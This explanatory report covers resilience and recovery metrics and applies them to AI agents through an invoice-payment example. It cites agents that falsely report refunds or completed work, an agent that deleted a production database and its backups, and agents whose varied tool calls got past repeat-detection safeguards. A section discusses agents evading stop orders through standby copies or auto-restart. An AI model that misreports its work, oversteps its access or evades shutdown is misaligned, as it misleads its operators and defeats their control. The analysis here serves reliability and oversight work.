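If both systems are agents that normally process 100 invoices an hour, one percent-hour of lost performance equals one unprocessed invoice. System A leaves 100 invoices unprocessed during its recovery and System B leaves 40, so B does better even though its performance dropped four times as far.

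Analysts often convert the area into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing actual output by expected output over a chosen period. *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) credits this ratio to Ouyang and Dueñas-Osorio (2012). *Toward Models of Impact and Recovery of the US Western Grid* (2022), a study of earthquake damage to power supplies, uses a version with a constant baseline *P*₀:

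*R* = ∫ *P*(*t*) d*t* / (*P*₀ × *T*), taken from 0 to *T*

Here *P*(*t*) is actual performance and *T* is the length of the window. Over ten hours, full output would be 1,000 percent-hours. System A therefore scores 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.90, and System B scores 1 − 40/1,000 = 0.96.

Over the first hour alone, the ranking reverses. System A climbs from 80% to 82% and scores 0.81, its average for the hour, while System B climbs from 20% to 100% and scores 0.60. A scores higher over any window shorter than about two hours and a quarter, where the two scores are equal, and B scores higher over any longer one. Over very long windows the scores are nearly equal again. For a 30-day month, A scores 0.9986 and B scores 0.9994.

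Hosseini and colleagues also describe a shortcut by Zobel for triangular losses. If *X* is the fraction of performance lost, *T* the recovery time and *T*\* the length of the window, then

*R* = 1 − *XT* / (2*T*\*)

This gives the same 0.90 and 0.96 for a ten-hour window. It works only if the system recovers within the window, so it can't score System A over the first hour.

Zobel recognised that very different shocks can produce the same score, because the score depends only on the product of depth and recovery time. A system that fell to 20% and took two and a half hours to recover would lose 100 percent-hours, as much as System A. The area can be the same for an office that had a slow afternoon and one that almost stopped working, though the two might need different remedies.

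Hosseini and colleagues point out that the triangle assumes full performance before the shock, an immediate drop and a recovery that begins at once. In a real outage, staff may take hours to notice a fault and find its cause. The Western Grid study therefore also measures four features of the curve separately: how fast performance falls, how far it falls, how long the system stays damaged before restoration begins, and how fast it recovers.

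A company can use these separate figures to decide where to spend its money. In the database slowdown described earlier, output stayed at 30 invoices an hour for two hours and climbed back to normal during the third. If the climb was linear, the agent lost 2 × 70 + ½ × 70 = 175 invoices of output. Halving the climb to 30 minutes would reduce the loss to 157.5. Starting the repair an hour sooner would reduce it to 105, so a better alarm would help the company far more than a faster repair.

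Depth alone is also a poor guide. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026), a paper on large networks of machines and computers, measures resistance by the largest deviation after a disturbance, but warns that this peak does not measure how long the disturbance lasts or how much harm builds up.

The area also leaves out the cost of recovery. If System B recovers in an hour only because the company pays engineers to stay on call every night, their wages are part of the cost of the shock, but the area doesn't include them. Vugrin and colleagues, whose work Clédel and colleagues summarise, add the resources spent on recovery to the performance lost.

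### The share of the loss recovered

A manager in the middle of an outage may want to know how much of the lost performance has already come back. Henry and Ramirez-Marquez (2012), in *Generic metrics and quantitative approaches for system resilience*, proposed measures of resilience that change over time. Hosseini and colleagues give the central formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is

*Я*(*t*) = [*φ*(*t*) − *φ*(*t*d)] / [*φ*(*t*₀) − *φ*(*t*d)]

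The function *φ* is performance, *t*₀ is a time before the shock and *t*d is the time when the system has reached its disrupted level. The numerator is the performance regained by time *t*, and the denominator is the performance lost. The result is 0 at the bottom of the drop and 1 after a full recovery.

One hour after the shock, System A has climbed from 80% to 82% of normal. It has regained 2 of the 20 points it lost, so it scores 0.10, while System B has recovered fully and scores 1. However, a system with a higher score can still be providing worse service. After 30 minutes, B has regained half its loss and scores 0.5, but it is working at only 60% of normal. A has regained a twentieth of its loss and scores 0.05, but it is working at 81% and so serves customers better at that point.

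An earlier version of the measure has the same effect. In *A Generic Quantitative Approach to Resilience*, Henry and Ramirez-Marquez (2010) compared a system that falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 90 with one that falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90. The first scores 50% and the second 75%, so the system that fell further gets the better score even though both end at the same level. This follows from defining resilience as bouncing back, so the size of the fall needs to be reported alongside the score.

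The same definition gives no score to a system that absorbs a shock completely, because the system has lost nothing and the formula would divide by zero. The 2010 paper attributes such a result to robustness or reliability instead. To give credit for avoided losses, an analyst can use a measure by the economist Adam Rose, which Hosseini and colleagues also describe. It divides the drop that a system avoided by the largest drop it could have suffered. If a database failure could stop the invoice agent completely but a local copy keeps output at 95%, the agent has avoided a drop of 95 out of a possible 100 points and scores 0.95. The worst case is hard to estimate, especially for a kind of shock that nobody has seen before.

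Recovery in one quantity can also hide a permanent loss in another. The 2010 paper applies its formula to Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm with offices in the North Tower of the World Trade Center. The attack of September 11, 2001 killed every employee at work there. The firm had duplicate computer systems in New Jersey and London, and less than two months later it was handling its usual volume of bond trades and 80% of its usual volume of stock trades. Trading eventually returned to its old level, which the paper counts as 100% resilience.

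That figure covers only trading volume. A score based on the number of staff would also return to 100% once the firm had hired replacements. The formula compares levels before and after a shock, so it cannot represent an irreversible loss. On a much smaller scale, an invoice agent that sends $50,000 to a fraudster has also recovered fully by this measure if it is back to processing 100 invoices an hour by lunchtime.

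### Minimum service and maximum delay

Some services are of little use below a certain level of output. Suppose about half of each hour's invoices are due the same day, so the company requires at least 50% of normal output at all times. System A never falls below 80%, so it always meets the requirement. System B starts at 20% and regains 80 points in an hour, so it needs 30/80 of an hour, or 22.5 minutes, to reach 50%. Until then it is below the minimum, even though its total loss is less than half of System A's.

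Some definitions of resilience require an acceptable level of service. Clédel and colleagues conclude that, under these definitions, a system that falls below that threshold is not resilient. By that rule, System A passes and System B fails, the opposite of the ranking by area. Poulin and Kane found only one publication that compared summary measures. It applied threshold measures and area measures to a traffic system, and the two types led to different recommendations.

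A threshold is a crude measure on its own. A system that works at 51% for a week meets a 50% minimum despite losing 8,232 percent-hours, while one that falls to 49% for one minute fails despite losing less than one percent-hour. Recording the length of each breach, such as System B's 22.5 minutes, at least separates brief lapses from long ones.

Time limits work in a similar way. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a measure that combines a maximum acceptable loss *r*\* with a maximum acceptable recovery time *t*\*:

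resilience = probability that *r*₀ < *r*\* and *t*₁ < *t*\*

where *r*₀ is the initial loss and *t*₁ is the time to full recovery. If the company accepts an initial loss of up to 50 points and a recovery time of up to four hours, both example systems fail. System A takes too long and System B falls too far. If a third system kept within both limits in 17 of 20 representative outages, its estimated resilience would be 0.85. The result depends on which outages the company includes, because 20 mild ones would give a flattering estimate.

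Francis and Bekera's measure, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, multiplies three factors: the share of performance left just after the shock, the share the system finally regains, and a speed factor that accounts for the longest acceptable delay in recovery. Systems A and B both regain full performance, so the second factor is 1 for each. The first factor is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so B needs a speed factor four times as high to match A. Multiplying the factors fixes how much extra speed makes up for a deeper loss, and a company for which depth matters more would need a different formula.

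### Return speed and the size of a shock

All the calculations for Systems A and B assume that the system does recover. As Holling argued, a system that returns quickly from small disturbances may fail to return from a large one. A simple equation shows how both properties can vary separately:

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*(1 − *x*/*c*)

Here *x* is the distance from the normal state, *x* = 0. The left side is how fast *x* changes. The constant *k* sets the speed of return, and *c* is the distance beyond which the system does not return.

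For the invoice agent, *x* could be the number of late invoices, in hundreds, with time in hours. The agent can clear a short queue, but a long one creates more work because suppliers resend unpaid invoices and requests time out and repeat. Beyond a certain length, work arrives faster than the agent can finish it, so the queue keeps growing.

The equation represents three cases:

1. When *x* is between 0 and *c*, the bracket is positive and the whole right side is negative. The distance shrinks, and the system returns to normal.
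2. When *x* equals *c*, the right side is zero. The system stays where it is, but the slightest push will move it one way or the other.
3. When *x* is greater than *c*, the bracket is negative and the right side is positive. The distance grows, and the system moves further and further from normal.

When the system is very close to normal, *x*/*c* is tiny and the equation reduces to d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*. A small disturbance then fades exponentially, falling to 37% of its original size in a time of 1/*k*. This return time is the measure of engineering resilience. The distance *c* measures ecological resilience, at least for a single sudden shock that pushes the system in one direction.

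System C has *k* = 2 and *c* = 1, and System D has *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 4. For small disturbances, the return time is half an hour for System C and two hours for System D. The table shows how long each system takes to reduce its queue to five invoices (*x* = 0.05) after each of two shocks.

| Shock | System C (*k* = 2, *c* = 1) | System D (*k* = 0.5, *c* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 late invoices (*x* = 0.5) | About 1.5 hours | About 4.8 hours |
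| 200 late invoices (*x* = 2) | Never | About 8.7 hours |

System C clearly does better after the small shock. After the large one, its queue starts growing by −2 × 2 × (1 − 2) = 4, or 400 invoices an hour, while System D's queue starts shrinking by 50 an hour. A company that tested both systems with only 50 late invoices would choose System C without learning that 200 would make its queue grow.

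The equation is only an illustration. In it, *x* grows without limit past the point of no return, but a real system would settle into some other condition, such as a queue so long that the company switches the agent off. Real systems also have many variables, and *c* may depend on the kind of shock. For example, a queue of 200 invoices might be harmless if they all came from one supplier, but would produce 200 sets of reminders if each came from a different one.

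System D can absorb a much larger single shock than System C, but the two have the same limit for a steady stress. Suppose that extra late invoices keep arriving at a steady rate, in addition to the queue the equation describes. The pull back towards normal is strongest halfway to the point of no return, where it equals *kc*/4. For both systems, this is 0.5, or 50 invoices an hour. If extra late invoices arrive faster than that for long enough, either system will pass the point of no return.

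In practice, *c* is much harder to measure than *k*. Engineers can estimate *k* by causing small, harmless disturbances and timing the return. To find *c* by experiment, they have to apply shocks large enough that the system might not come back, so they would normally use a copy or a simulation. According to a review by Clédel and colleagues, Holling thought that measuring the distance between an ecosystem's stable states, and the probability of crossing it, would require an immense amount of knowledge. Clédel and colleagues also describe a related approach by Clark and Zonouz for computer-controlled machinery under attack. Engineers model the states from which the system can still return to safety, then calculate how strong an attack would have to be to push the system out of those states.

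The point of no return can also move. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide to protect trees from the spruce budworm. The spraying saved trees in the short term and helped the pulp mills expand. But it also left moderate infestations and plenty of foliage over ever larger areas, which made the forest vulnerable to a more intense outbreak than anyone had seen before. In the equation, *c* had shrunk while the forest looked healthy. An old measurement of *c* may therefore be misleading, particularly if the system has changed since.

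### Baselines, windows and required service

Every measure requires choices that the final number does not reveal.

| Measure | Baseline | Time window | Required service level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Working without failure | The length of the uninterrupted run, such as 24 hours | A definition of failure |
| Availability | Continuous or scheduled operation | Long enough to include many failures and repairs | A line between "up" and "down" |
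| Loss area | Performance expected without the shock | From the shock to full recovery, or a fixed period | None |
| Share of loss recovered | Performance before the shock | One chosen moment after the shock | None |
| Time below a minimum | Whatever counts as 100%, if the minimum is a percentage | The period in which breaches matter | The minimum itself |
| Return speed | A steady normal state | Long enough to observe the return | None |
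| Absorbable disturbance | A steady normal state | Long enough to distinguish slow recovery from none | A boundary between recovery and lasting change |

Poulin and Kane distinguish three kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline stays at one value, such as 100 invoices an hour. A time-varying baseline follows the usual daily or monthly pattern but doesn't adjust for the shock. A responsive baseline also changes when the shock alters demand. If 20 invoices normally arrive in an hour at night and the agent processes 10, its performance is 10% against the fixed baseline and 50% against the time-varying one.

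*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) calculates its area ratio by comparing each measured series with a matching baseline series. This can remove ordinary fluctuations, but the baseline can't show any change in demand caused by the shock.

Demand often changes. Poulin and Kane report that three years after Hurricane Katrina, some regions had only half as many electricity customers as before. A power company that supplied every remaining customer in such a region would have recovered fully when measured against present demand, but only halfway when measured against the old baseline. The first measure is more useful for judging the company's repairs, and the second for assessing the region.

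Gradual decline raises a similar problem. Clédel and colleagues describe a measure by Ayyub in which expected performance falls as a system ages. Suppose the invoice agent's accuracy had already fallen to 96% of its original level before a database outage, and it returns to 96% afterwards. The agent has recovered completely relative to the ageing baseline, but it is still four points below its original level. The ageing baseline isolates the effect of the outage, but a company that updates its baseline after every decline could record a series of complete recoveries while the agent gets steadily worse.

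A poor baseline can also make a system look better than it is. Poulin and Kane cite a comparison in which Los Angeles commuters faced longer delays on ordinary days than Jacksonville commuters, but Los Angeles traffic was more resilient to disruption. Drivers there would gain little from a quick return to normal, because normal delays were already long. Reporting the actual delays alongside the normalised score would make this clear.

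The measured loss also depends on how the analyst treats catch-up work. One of the invoice agent designs described earlier stops for an hour and then clears its backlog by running at 150 invoices an hour for two hours. The total loss is zero if the analyst lets this surplus cancel the earlier shortfall, but 100 percent-hours if the analyst counts only performance below 100%. The company has processed every invoice, but 100 were late, so the choice of method depends on whether lateness does any harm.

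The start of the window can change the result as much as its length. Suppose the order database fails for four hours. The agent works normally from a local copy for the first three, stops completely for the fourth, and resumes when the database returns. If the window starts when the database fails, the agent scores 0.75. If it starts when output drops, the agent scores 0. Poulin and Kane warn that starting the window at the drop undervalues resistance, because it leaves out the period when the system was resisting the failure.

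Some analysts end the window at the average recovery time, which cuts off slow recoveries. Others end it at the longest recovery time, which doesn't exist if one of the systems never recovers. A third approach uses a limit from outside the system, such as how long a region's fresh water reserves will last. For the invoice agent, that limit would be a payment deadline. If all payments are due in an hour, the first-hour scores of 0.81 and 0.60 are the relevant ones. If they are due tomorrow, System B's smaller total loss matters more.

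A window can also be too short to show whether a system is recovering. In System D, a queue of 390 invoices will eventually clear, while a queue of 410 will grow forever. After an hour, the first will have shrunk to about 384 and the second will have grown to about 417. The number of arrivals normally fluctuates, so nobody could be confident from one hour's data which queue was recovering.

Averaging the curves from several shocks can also hide failures. Suppose that in five of ten outages a backup keeps output at 100%, and in the other five the backup fails and output drops to 20%. The average curve falls only to 60%, which is above the 50% minimum, even though output fell below that minimum in half the outages. Poulin and Kane warn that condensing many curves into one "expected" curve can introduce fundamental flaws of this sort. It is more useful to count the outages that breach the minimum,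 which in this example is five out of ten.

*Toward Metrics for Cyber Resilience* argues that resilience measures depend so heavily on context that a general set is impractical for computer systems. Systems A and B support that view, since neither is better for every deadline and minimum service level. A fair comparison for a particular purpose is still possible. For example, a company choosing between two invoice agents can subject both to the same shock and fix the baseline, the window and the minimum service level before it sees the results.

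## Which of these ideas carry over to AI agents?

The classical measures of recovery assume that somebody notices each failure, that a part is either working or not, that separate parts fail independently, that the failure rate stays roughly constant, and that a repair puts everything back as it was. None of these assumptions is strictly true of ordinary computers, and they fit AI agents even less well.

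### Failures that look like success

A crashed server stops answering, so even a simple monitor can detect the failure. An agent can fail and still report that the job is done. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and compared what the agents told customers with the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% of those on retail tasks, the agent reported an action, such as a refund, that had never happened. The share was 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom tasks may differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking caused the lower share.

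A second model is a weak monitor for detecting when an agent falsely claims success. Given one false success and one real one, none of the judge models Advani tested would pick out the false one more than about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 83% on tasks it had not seen.

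Ordinary software tests also miss some failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 study of seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks, found 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs. Monitors can fail silently too. In the personal-assistant system that Wu runs, 67 automated checks executed empty code for months and passed every time. A backup in the same system failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. Wu estimates that silent failures took 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair, so a measure that covers only the repair would leave out most of the damage.

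### Neither up nor down

An agent can be available by one test and unavailable by another at the same time. In another of Wu's incidents, the agent wrote notes into a file that the surrounding software reserved for control messages. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every user with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. The software removed the code before delivery, so users received nothing, although every component was working as designed.

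Suppose the invoice agent's harness runs for a full 24 hours. The database is down for two of those hours, and for another seven the agent takes the wrong total from one supplier's invoices. The agent's availability is 100% if "up" means that the program is running, 92% if it means that invoices are going through, and 63% if it means that every payment is correct. The last definition is harsh because it counts all seven hours as downtime, although the agent was still paying the other suppliers correctly.

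Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a third verdict besides "pass" and "fail", "indeterminate", for a test that may not have run properly on the work it was meant to check. The right response is then to repeat the test, whereas a "fail" would lead the system to throw away work that may be sound.

### Copies that fail together

Engineers often protect a service by running several copies of a part. Suppose three copies of the invoice agent read every invoice, each copy picks the wrong total 10% of the time, and the harness goes with the majority. If the copies err independently, the probability that at least two of them are wrong is

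3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so voting reduces the errors from 10 in 100 invoices to about three. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making agents more reliable by voting, starts from this assumption for repeated calls to one model with different random seeds, though it also analyses what happens when the assumption fails. A new seed changes the random choices a model makes as it writes. It doesn't change an instruction to extract "the total" from an invoice that shows two, so all three copies may well choose the same wrong one.

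Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies one of their standard models to groups of agents. The model splits the probability of failure into one part for agents failing independently and another for all of them failing at once. If half of the invoice agent's errors have a shared cause, all three copies get five invoices in 100 wrong, and independent errors add a little under one more, for a total of about 5.8. If all the errors have a shared cause, the total is 10 and the extra copies don't help. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding agents does not protect against that.

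Software engineers found the same problem with human programmers decades ago. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to the programmers interpreting ambiguous specifications in the same way.

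Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A buyer who picks the three most accurate models may therefore get three that make similar mistakes.

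This correlation limits what voting can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). This is about twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate. These tests used exam questions. Agents that gather their own evidence might make more varied mistakes, or more similar ones if they all read the same forged document.

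Copies can also share a supplier or a password. Three agents that call the same hosted model all stop when the provider runs out of capacity. Jarmak describes a practitioner's account from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, along with the backups, because the same credentials gave access to both. Nobody has independently confirmed the story, but any company can check whether one password gives access to both its data and its backups.

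### A failure rate that does not stay still

A record of past failures predicts future ones only if the system and its work stay much the same. A hosted model can change overnight when the provider releases a new version, even if the company doesn't change its own code. Suppose a clerk checks 300 of the invoice agent's payments and finds them all correct. If errors are independent, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the clerk would need about 3,000 correct payments in a row, or 30 hours of the agent's output. After a model update, those checks apply only to the old version. Even if the new version has the same error rate, it may make mistakes with different suppliers.

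Judging by Wu's records, the kind of failure can change even when the frequency does not. Silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate over the eight weeks of the study, but in new forms. An audit of 15 incidents found that the checks already in place could not have fully caught any of them. In 13 cases, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the failures in the same class. The mean time between failures over those weeks might have predicted when the next failure would come, but not what it would damage or how long it would take to repair.

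### What a restart leaves unrepaired

Restarting an AI agent doesn't repair the damage its failure can do to its records or to other people's bank accounts. Jarmak distinguishes a running attempt from the task it is meant to complete and from its effects on outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, adds that a false or outdated note in an agent's memory can influence it long after the session that produced the note. Recovery may therefore have to cover the running process, the task, the agent's memory and the outside systems it affected.

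Imagine the invoice agent receives the bill, which lists $1,310 of new work and an account total of $4,310. It saves a note that this supplier wants the account total, orders a payment of $4,310, and crashes before recording the payment. The harness then restarts the agent.

| What needs to recover | Its condition after the restart | What would restore it | Time in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
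| Running process | Working again | The restart itself | 30 seconds |
| Task | The invoice is still marked unpaid | Asking the payment service what happened and recording the answer | 20 minutes |
| Memory | The false note is still there | Finding and deleting the note, then checking decisions that relied on it | A month, when the next bill from the supplier looks wrong |
| Outside world | The supplier has $3,000 too much | A refund | Six weeks |

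The company could truthfully report a recovery time of 30 seconds or of six weeks. The shorter figure covers only restarting the process. If the restarted agent simply retries the unpaid invoice, it may also pay it twice.

Restoring last night's copy of the agent's memory removes the false note, but it also removes the record of today's genuine payments. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that restoring an agent's saved state does not in general restore payment systems, mailboxes or databases, so the agent resumes with an out-of-date memory of them. The model may also choose different actions after a restore. In the experiments reported in *ACRFence* (2026), agents issued different tool calls, which got past safeguards designed to recognise exact repeats of earlier calls.

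A process can recover without the task making any progress. Jarmak describes a coding agent that resumed another agent's work and found a nearly completed task list and a folder with no unfinished edits. The earlier agent had changed nothing. The new agent ticked off the remaining steps and reported that the work was complete, again without changing anything.

### What still works

Quick restarts remain useful as long as a crash destroys only the running process. Jarmak advises keeping the plan, the record of progress and a log of events outside the running agent, so that a replacement can take over. A company can test this by stopping the agent partway through a job. Using only the stored records, the replacement should identify the same completed steps and choose the same next step as the original agent.

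Jarmak cites Netflix, which began coordinating its cloud operations with software that records each step and reissues unfinished work. The team that made the change reported that the share of deployments lost to temporary faults fell from about 4% to 0.0001%. The change altered several things at once, however, and the system was not an AI agent. The evidence from AI agents is more limited. In 60 runs of one research system, the only invalid run came from the version without saved checkpoints.

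Checkpoints work well for steps that a computer can safely repeat, such as reading an invoice. A payment needs more care because the agent may crash after the bank accepts it but before the harness records it. Jarmak recommends giving each payment one permanent identifier, so that the bank can recognise a second request for the same payment. If the bank can't do this, the harness should mark the payment as unknown and ask a person to check whether it went through, since a wrong guess could mean paying twice or not at all.

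Redundancy also carries over, especially when the second check works differently from the first. A program that compares each payment with the purchase order would catch the $4,310 error, whereas two more copies of the model might repeat it. Copies can still help, though. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites work by Hatton showing that multiple versions can improve reliability even when their failures are correlated. In the invoice example, voting still reduced the errors from 10 to 5.8.

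Graceful degradation may be more valuable for agents than for most software, because a missing answer is usually easier to deal with than a false one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a harness that checks whether tool results are consistent and can withhold a result that keeps failing the check. With faults in a quarter of cases, it answered 67% of the tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without the harness, the error rate was 24.6%, and only warning the model about suspect results left it close to that level. The harness left a third of the tasks unanswered, so it suits a company with clerks who can take them over.

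### Measuring recovery time in agents

The engineer Barak Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapted mean time to recovery to groups of cooperating agents. The measure covers what he calls cognitive faults, in which the agents' reasoning or coordination goes wrong while their programs may still be running. The recovery time for one fault is

Δ*T* = *t*r − *t*f

where *t*f is the time when the system detects the fault and *t*r is the time when coherent reasoning returns. The average of these times over all of an agent's faults is its MTTR-A, and the average over all agents is the MTTR-A of the system. Since a few long waits for human approval can distort an average, Or also suggests using the median.

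He divides each recovery time into three parts:

Δ*T* = *T*detect + *T*decide + *T*execute

The first is the time to detect the fault, the second is the time to choose a response, and the third is the time to carry it out.

Or also combines recovery time with the mean time between faults in a normalised recovery ratio:

*NRR* = 1 − MTTR / MTBF

This ratio is never higher than availability. To see why, let *a* stand for MTTR / MTBF. Dividing the top and bottom of the availability formula by MTBF turns it into 1 / (1 + *a*). Now multiply the ratio, 1 − *a*, by 1 + *a*. The product is 1 − *a*², which cannot be more than 1. Dividing both sides by 1 + *a* gives

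1 − *a* ≤ 1 / (1 + *a*)

An agent that works for 20 minutes on average and then takes two minutes to recover has *a* = 0.1, a ratio of 0.900 and an availability of 20/22, or 0.909. The ratio is lower because it divides the recovery time by the 20 minutes of work instead of by the whole 22-minute cycle. The gap between the two measures is *a*² / (1 + *a*), which grows as recovery takes longer relative to work. If recovery takes twice as long as work, the ratio is −1 and the availability is one third.

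To try out the measures, Or ran a simulated three-step workflow 200 times. The first step searched a collection of news articles and scored how closely the best match resembled the query. The second step flagged a fault if the score was below 0.6, or sometimes at random. The third step picked one of four recovery actions by weighted chance and simulated the delay.

| Recovery action | Runs | Median recovery time | 90% of recoveries took at most |
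|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the tool | 42 | 4.46 s | 5.40 s |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 s | 6.81 s |
| Return to an earlier state | 44 | 6.99 s | 7.45 s |
| Ask a person for approval | 21 | 12.22 s | 12.77 s |

The median over all runs was 6.21 seconds, the mean time between faults was 6.73 seconds, and the ratio was 0.077. Because the delays were simulated, the order of the four actions mostly reflects the simulation's settings. Few real approvers would answer in 12 seconds. The paper describes its environment as only partly realistic and calls for tests on real workflows that also measure whether the agents complete their tasks.

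The paper concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on recovery, and elsewhere gives about 10%, but neither figure fits the results. A system that works for 6.73 seconds and then recovers for 6.21 is working 52% of the time and recovering the other 48%. The 8% appears to be the ratio of 0.077, which is a lower bound on the share of time spent working. That share could be lower than 52% because the paper takes the time between faults from "inter-fault intervals". If these run from one fault to the next, they already include the recovery, and the system was working only about 8% of the time.

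The mathematics has two further problems. First, the proof of the lower bound uses the mean recovery time, but the experiment uses the median, which is smaller than the mean when a few recoveries are slow. Weighting the four medians in the table by their numbers of runs gives a rough mean of 6.5 seconds and lowers the ratio to about 0.03. The second problem is in a more cautious ratio that Or also proposes, which adds *k* standard deviations to the recovery time, with *k* = √((1 − *α*)/*α*) for a confidence level *α*. The inequality he relies on requires *k* = √(*α*/(1 − *α*)) instead. For 95% confidence, *k* should be 4.36, but his formula gives 0.23, which guarantees only 5% confidence.

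### When the clock starts

Or's definitions conflict over detection. The formal definition measures recovery time from when the system detects a fault, so detection time should always be zero, yet the three-part split of recovery time includes it. For a silent error, the choice of starting point can affect the result more than anything else. If the invoice agent begins taking wrong totals at 9 a.m., a clerk notices at 3 p.m., and the repair takes ten minutes, the recovery time is ten minutes measured from detection, or six hours and ten minutes measured from the first error.

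Mean recovery time leaves out faults that nobody detects. Suppose an agent has ten faults in a month, and each takes five minutes to repair once somebody knows about it. Six raise an alarm immediately, and the other four raise none. If nobody discovers those four, the mean recovery time is five minutes. If an auditor finds each of them three days after it began, the mean is still five minutes when measured from detection, but about 29 hours when measured from the start of the fault. Measuring from the start is more accurate because it includes the time a fault went unnoticed, but it makes the company that hired the auditor look almost 350 times worse than one that never checked. A recovery time therefore means little without an estimate of how many faults went undetected. A company can make that estimate by planting faults of its own and counting how many its monitors find.

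### An order to stop

An authorised shutdown can look like a failure on a performance curve. Suppose a finance director suspects fraud and orders the invoice agent to stop for three hours. One agent records the payment in progress, stops within ten seconds and stays off. Another switches to a standby provider and keeps paying. Measured by the area of lost performance, the first agent loses 300 percent-hours (100% of its performance for three hours) and the second loses nothing. A measure of recovery time also favours the second agent, because it was never down. A company that used such scores to choose or train its agents would be selecting for the ability to evade stop orders.

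Stopping on command is part of what the company needs the agent to do, so it is a mistake to treat the order to stop as a shock that the agent should overcome. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) includes two relevant design rules: a system should be able to move to a neutral state to prevent further damage, and people should be able to take over from it. Or's list of recovery actions also includes a controlled abort and a forced termination, although his experiment tested neither.

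The company can fix this by changing the baseline. From the moment of the order until an authorised person lifts it, the required number of payments is zero, and every payment the agent starts counts as an error. The company can then measure how quickly the agent stopped, whether it left a clear record of unfinished payments, and whether it resumed properly once it had permission.

It should also measure whether the agent stayed off, because the tools that make an agent resilient can undo a shutdown. A program that restarts the agent after every crash may restart it 30 seconds after the director stops it, and a standby copy may take over its queue. One solution is to store the stop order outside the agent and have the payment service check it before each payment, so that the order applies to every copy.

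If a fraudster forged a stop order to delay the company's payments, that would be an attack, and the lost output would count as damage. The defence is to verify who sent the order, not to let the agent decide whether the order is a good idea. A company might also relabel an embarrassing outage as a planned shutdown, so a stop should count as planned only if the order was logged before the agent stopped. A genuine shutdown still delays payments to suppliers, and the company should report those delays as a result of its own decision, not as a weakness of the agent.

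## How well do agents recover when tools and services fail?

Agents usually recover from brief, visible errors. They recover much less often from lasting faults, and least often when those faults produce plausible but wrong replies. Most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which testers cause faults on purpose to see how a system responds.

### Causing faults on purpose

Natural failures are unpredictable, so two agents rarely face the same ones. With fault injection, a tester can break the same tool at the same step for every agent and compare the results with a normal run. The method is much older than AI agents. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites a 1990 paper by Arlat and colleagues as a foundation for injecting hardware and software faults. Chaos engineering, which later extended the method to live services, grew out of Netflix's "Simian Army", a set of programs that caused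 failures in the company's live systems to test whether they would keep running.

To test an agent, researchers often place a small program between the harness and the tools. The program passes some calls through unchanged and delays, blocks or alters others. The invoice agent could encounter five common kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the invoice agent receives | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply within 30 seconds | Trying again, if a repeat is safe |
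| Rate limit | A refusal with the code 429 | Waiting, then trying again |
| Malformed reply | Half a purchase order, which the harness cannot read | Requesting it again or using another source |
| Changed data format | The amount under a new field name | Updating the program that reads the field |
| Plausible wrong reply | A well-formed purchase order for a different supplier | Comparing it with a second source |

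Faults also differ in how long they last. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody fixes it, a transient fault soon clears by itself, and an intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts. A single timeout isn't enough to tell which of the three caused it.

Injecting faults at random makes tests harder to score, since a sensible retry may fail only because the fault happened to persist. *Bench2Robust* (2026) therefore sets in advance whether a retry will work, the agent must switch tools, or no solution remains.

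Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 bug reports and code-change discussions from 1,774 public software projects to find out which faults are common. The projects provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified the discussions, and two researchers checked a sample of 117. Among the 13,824 failures with a clear type and duration, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. About 71% produced an explicit error, 19% returned wrong or unusable content without an explicit error, and 10% involved a delay or no reply.

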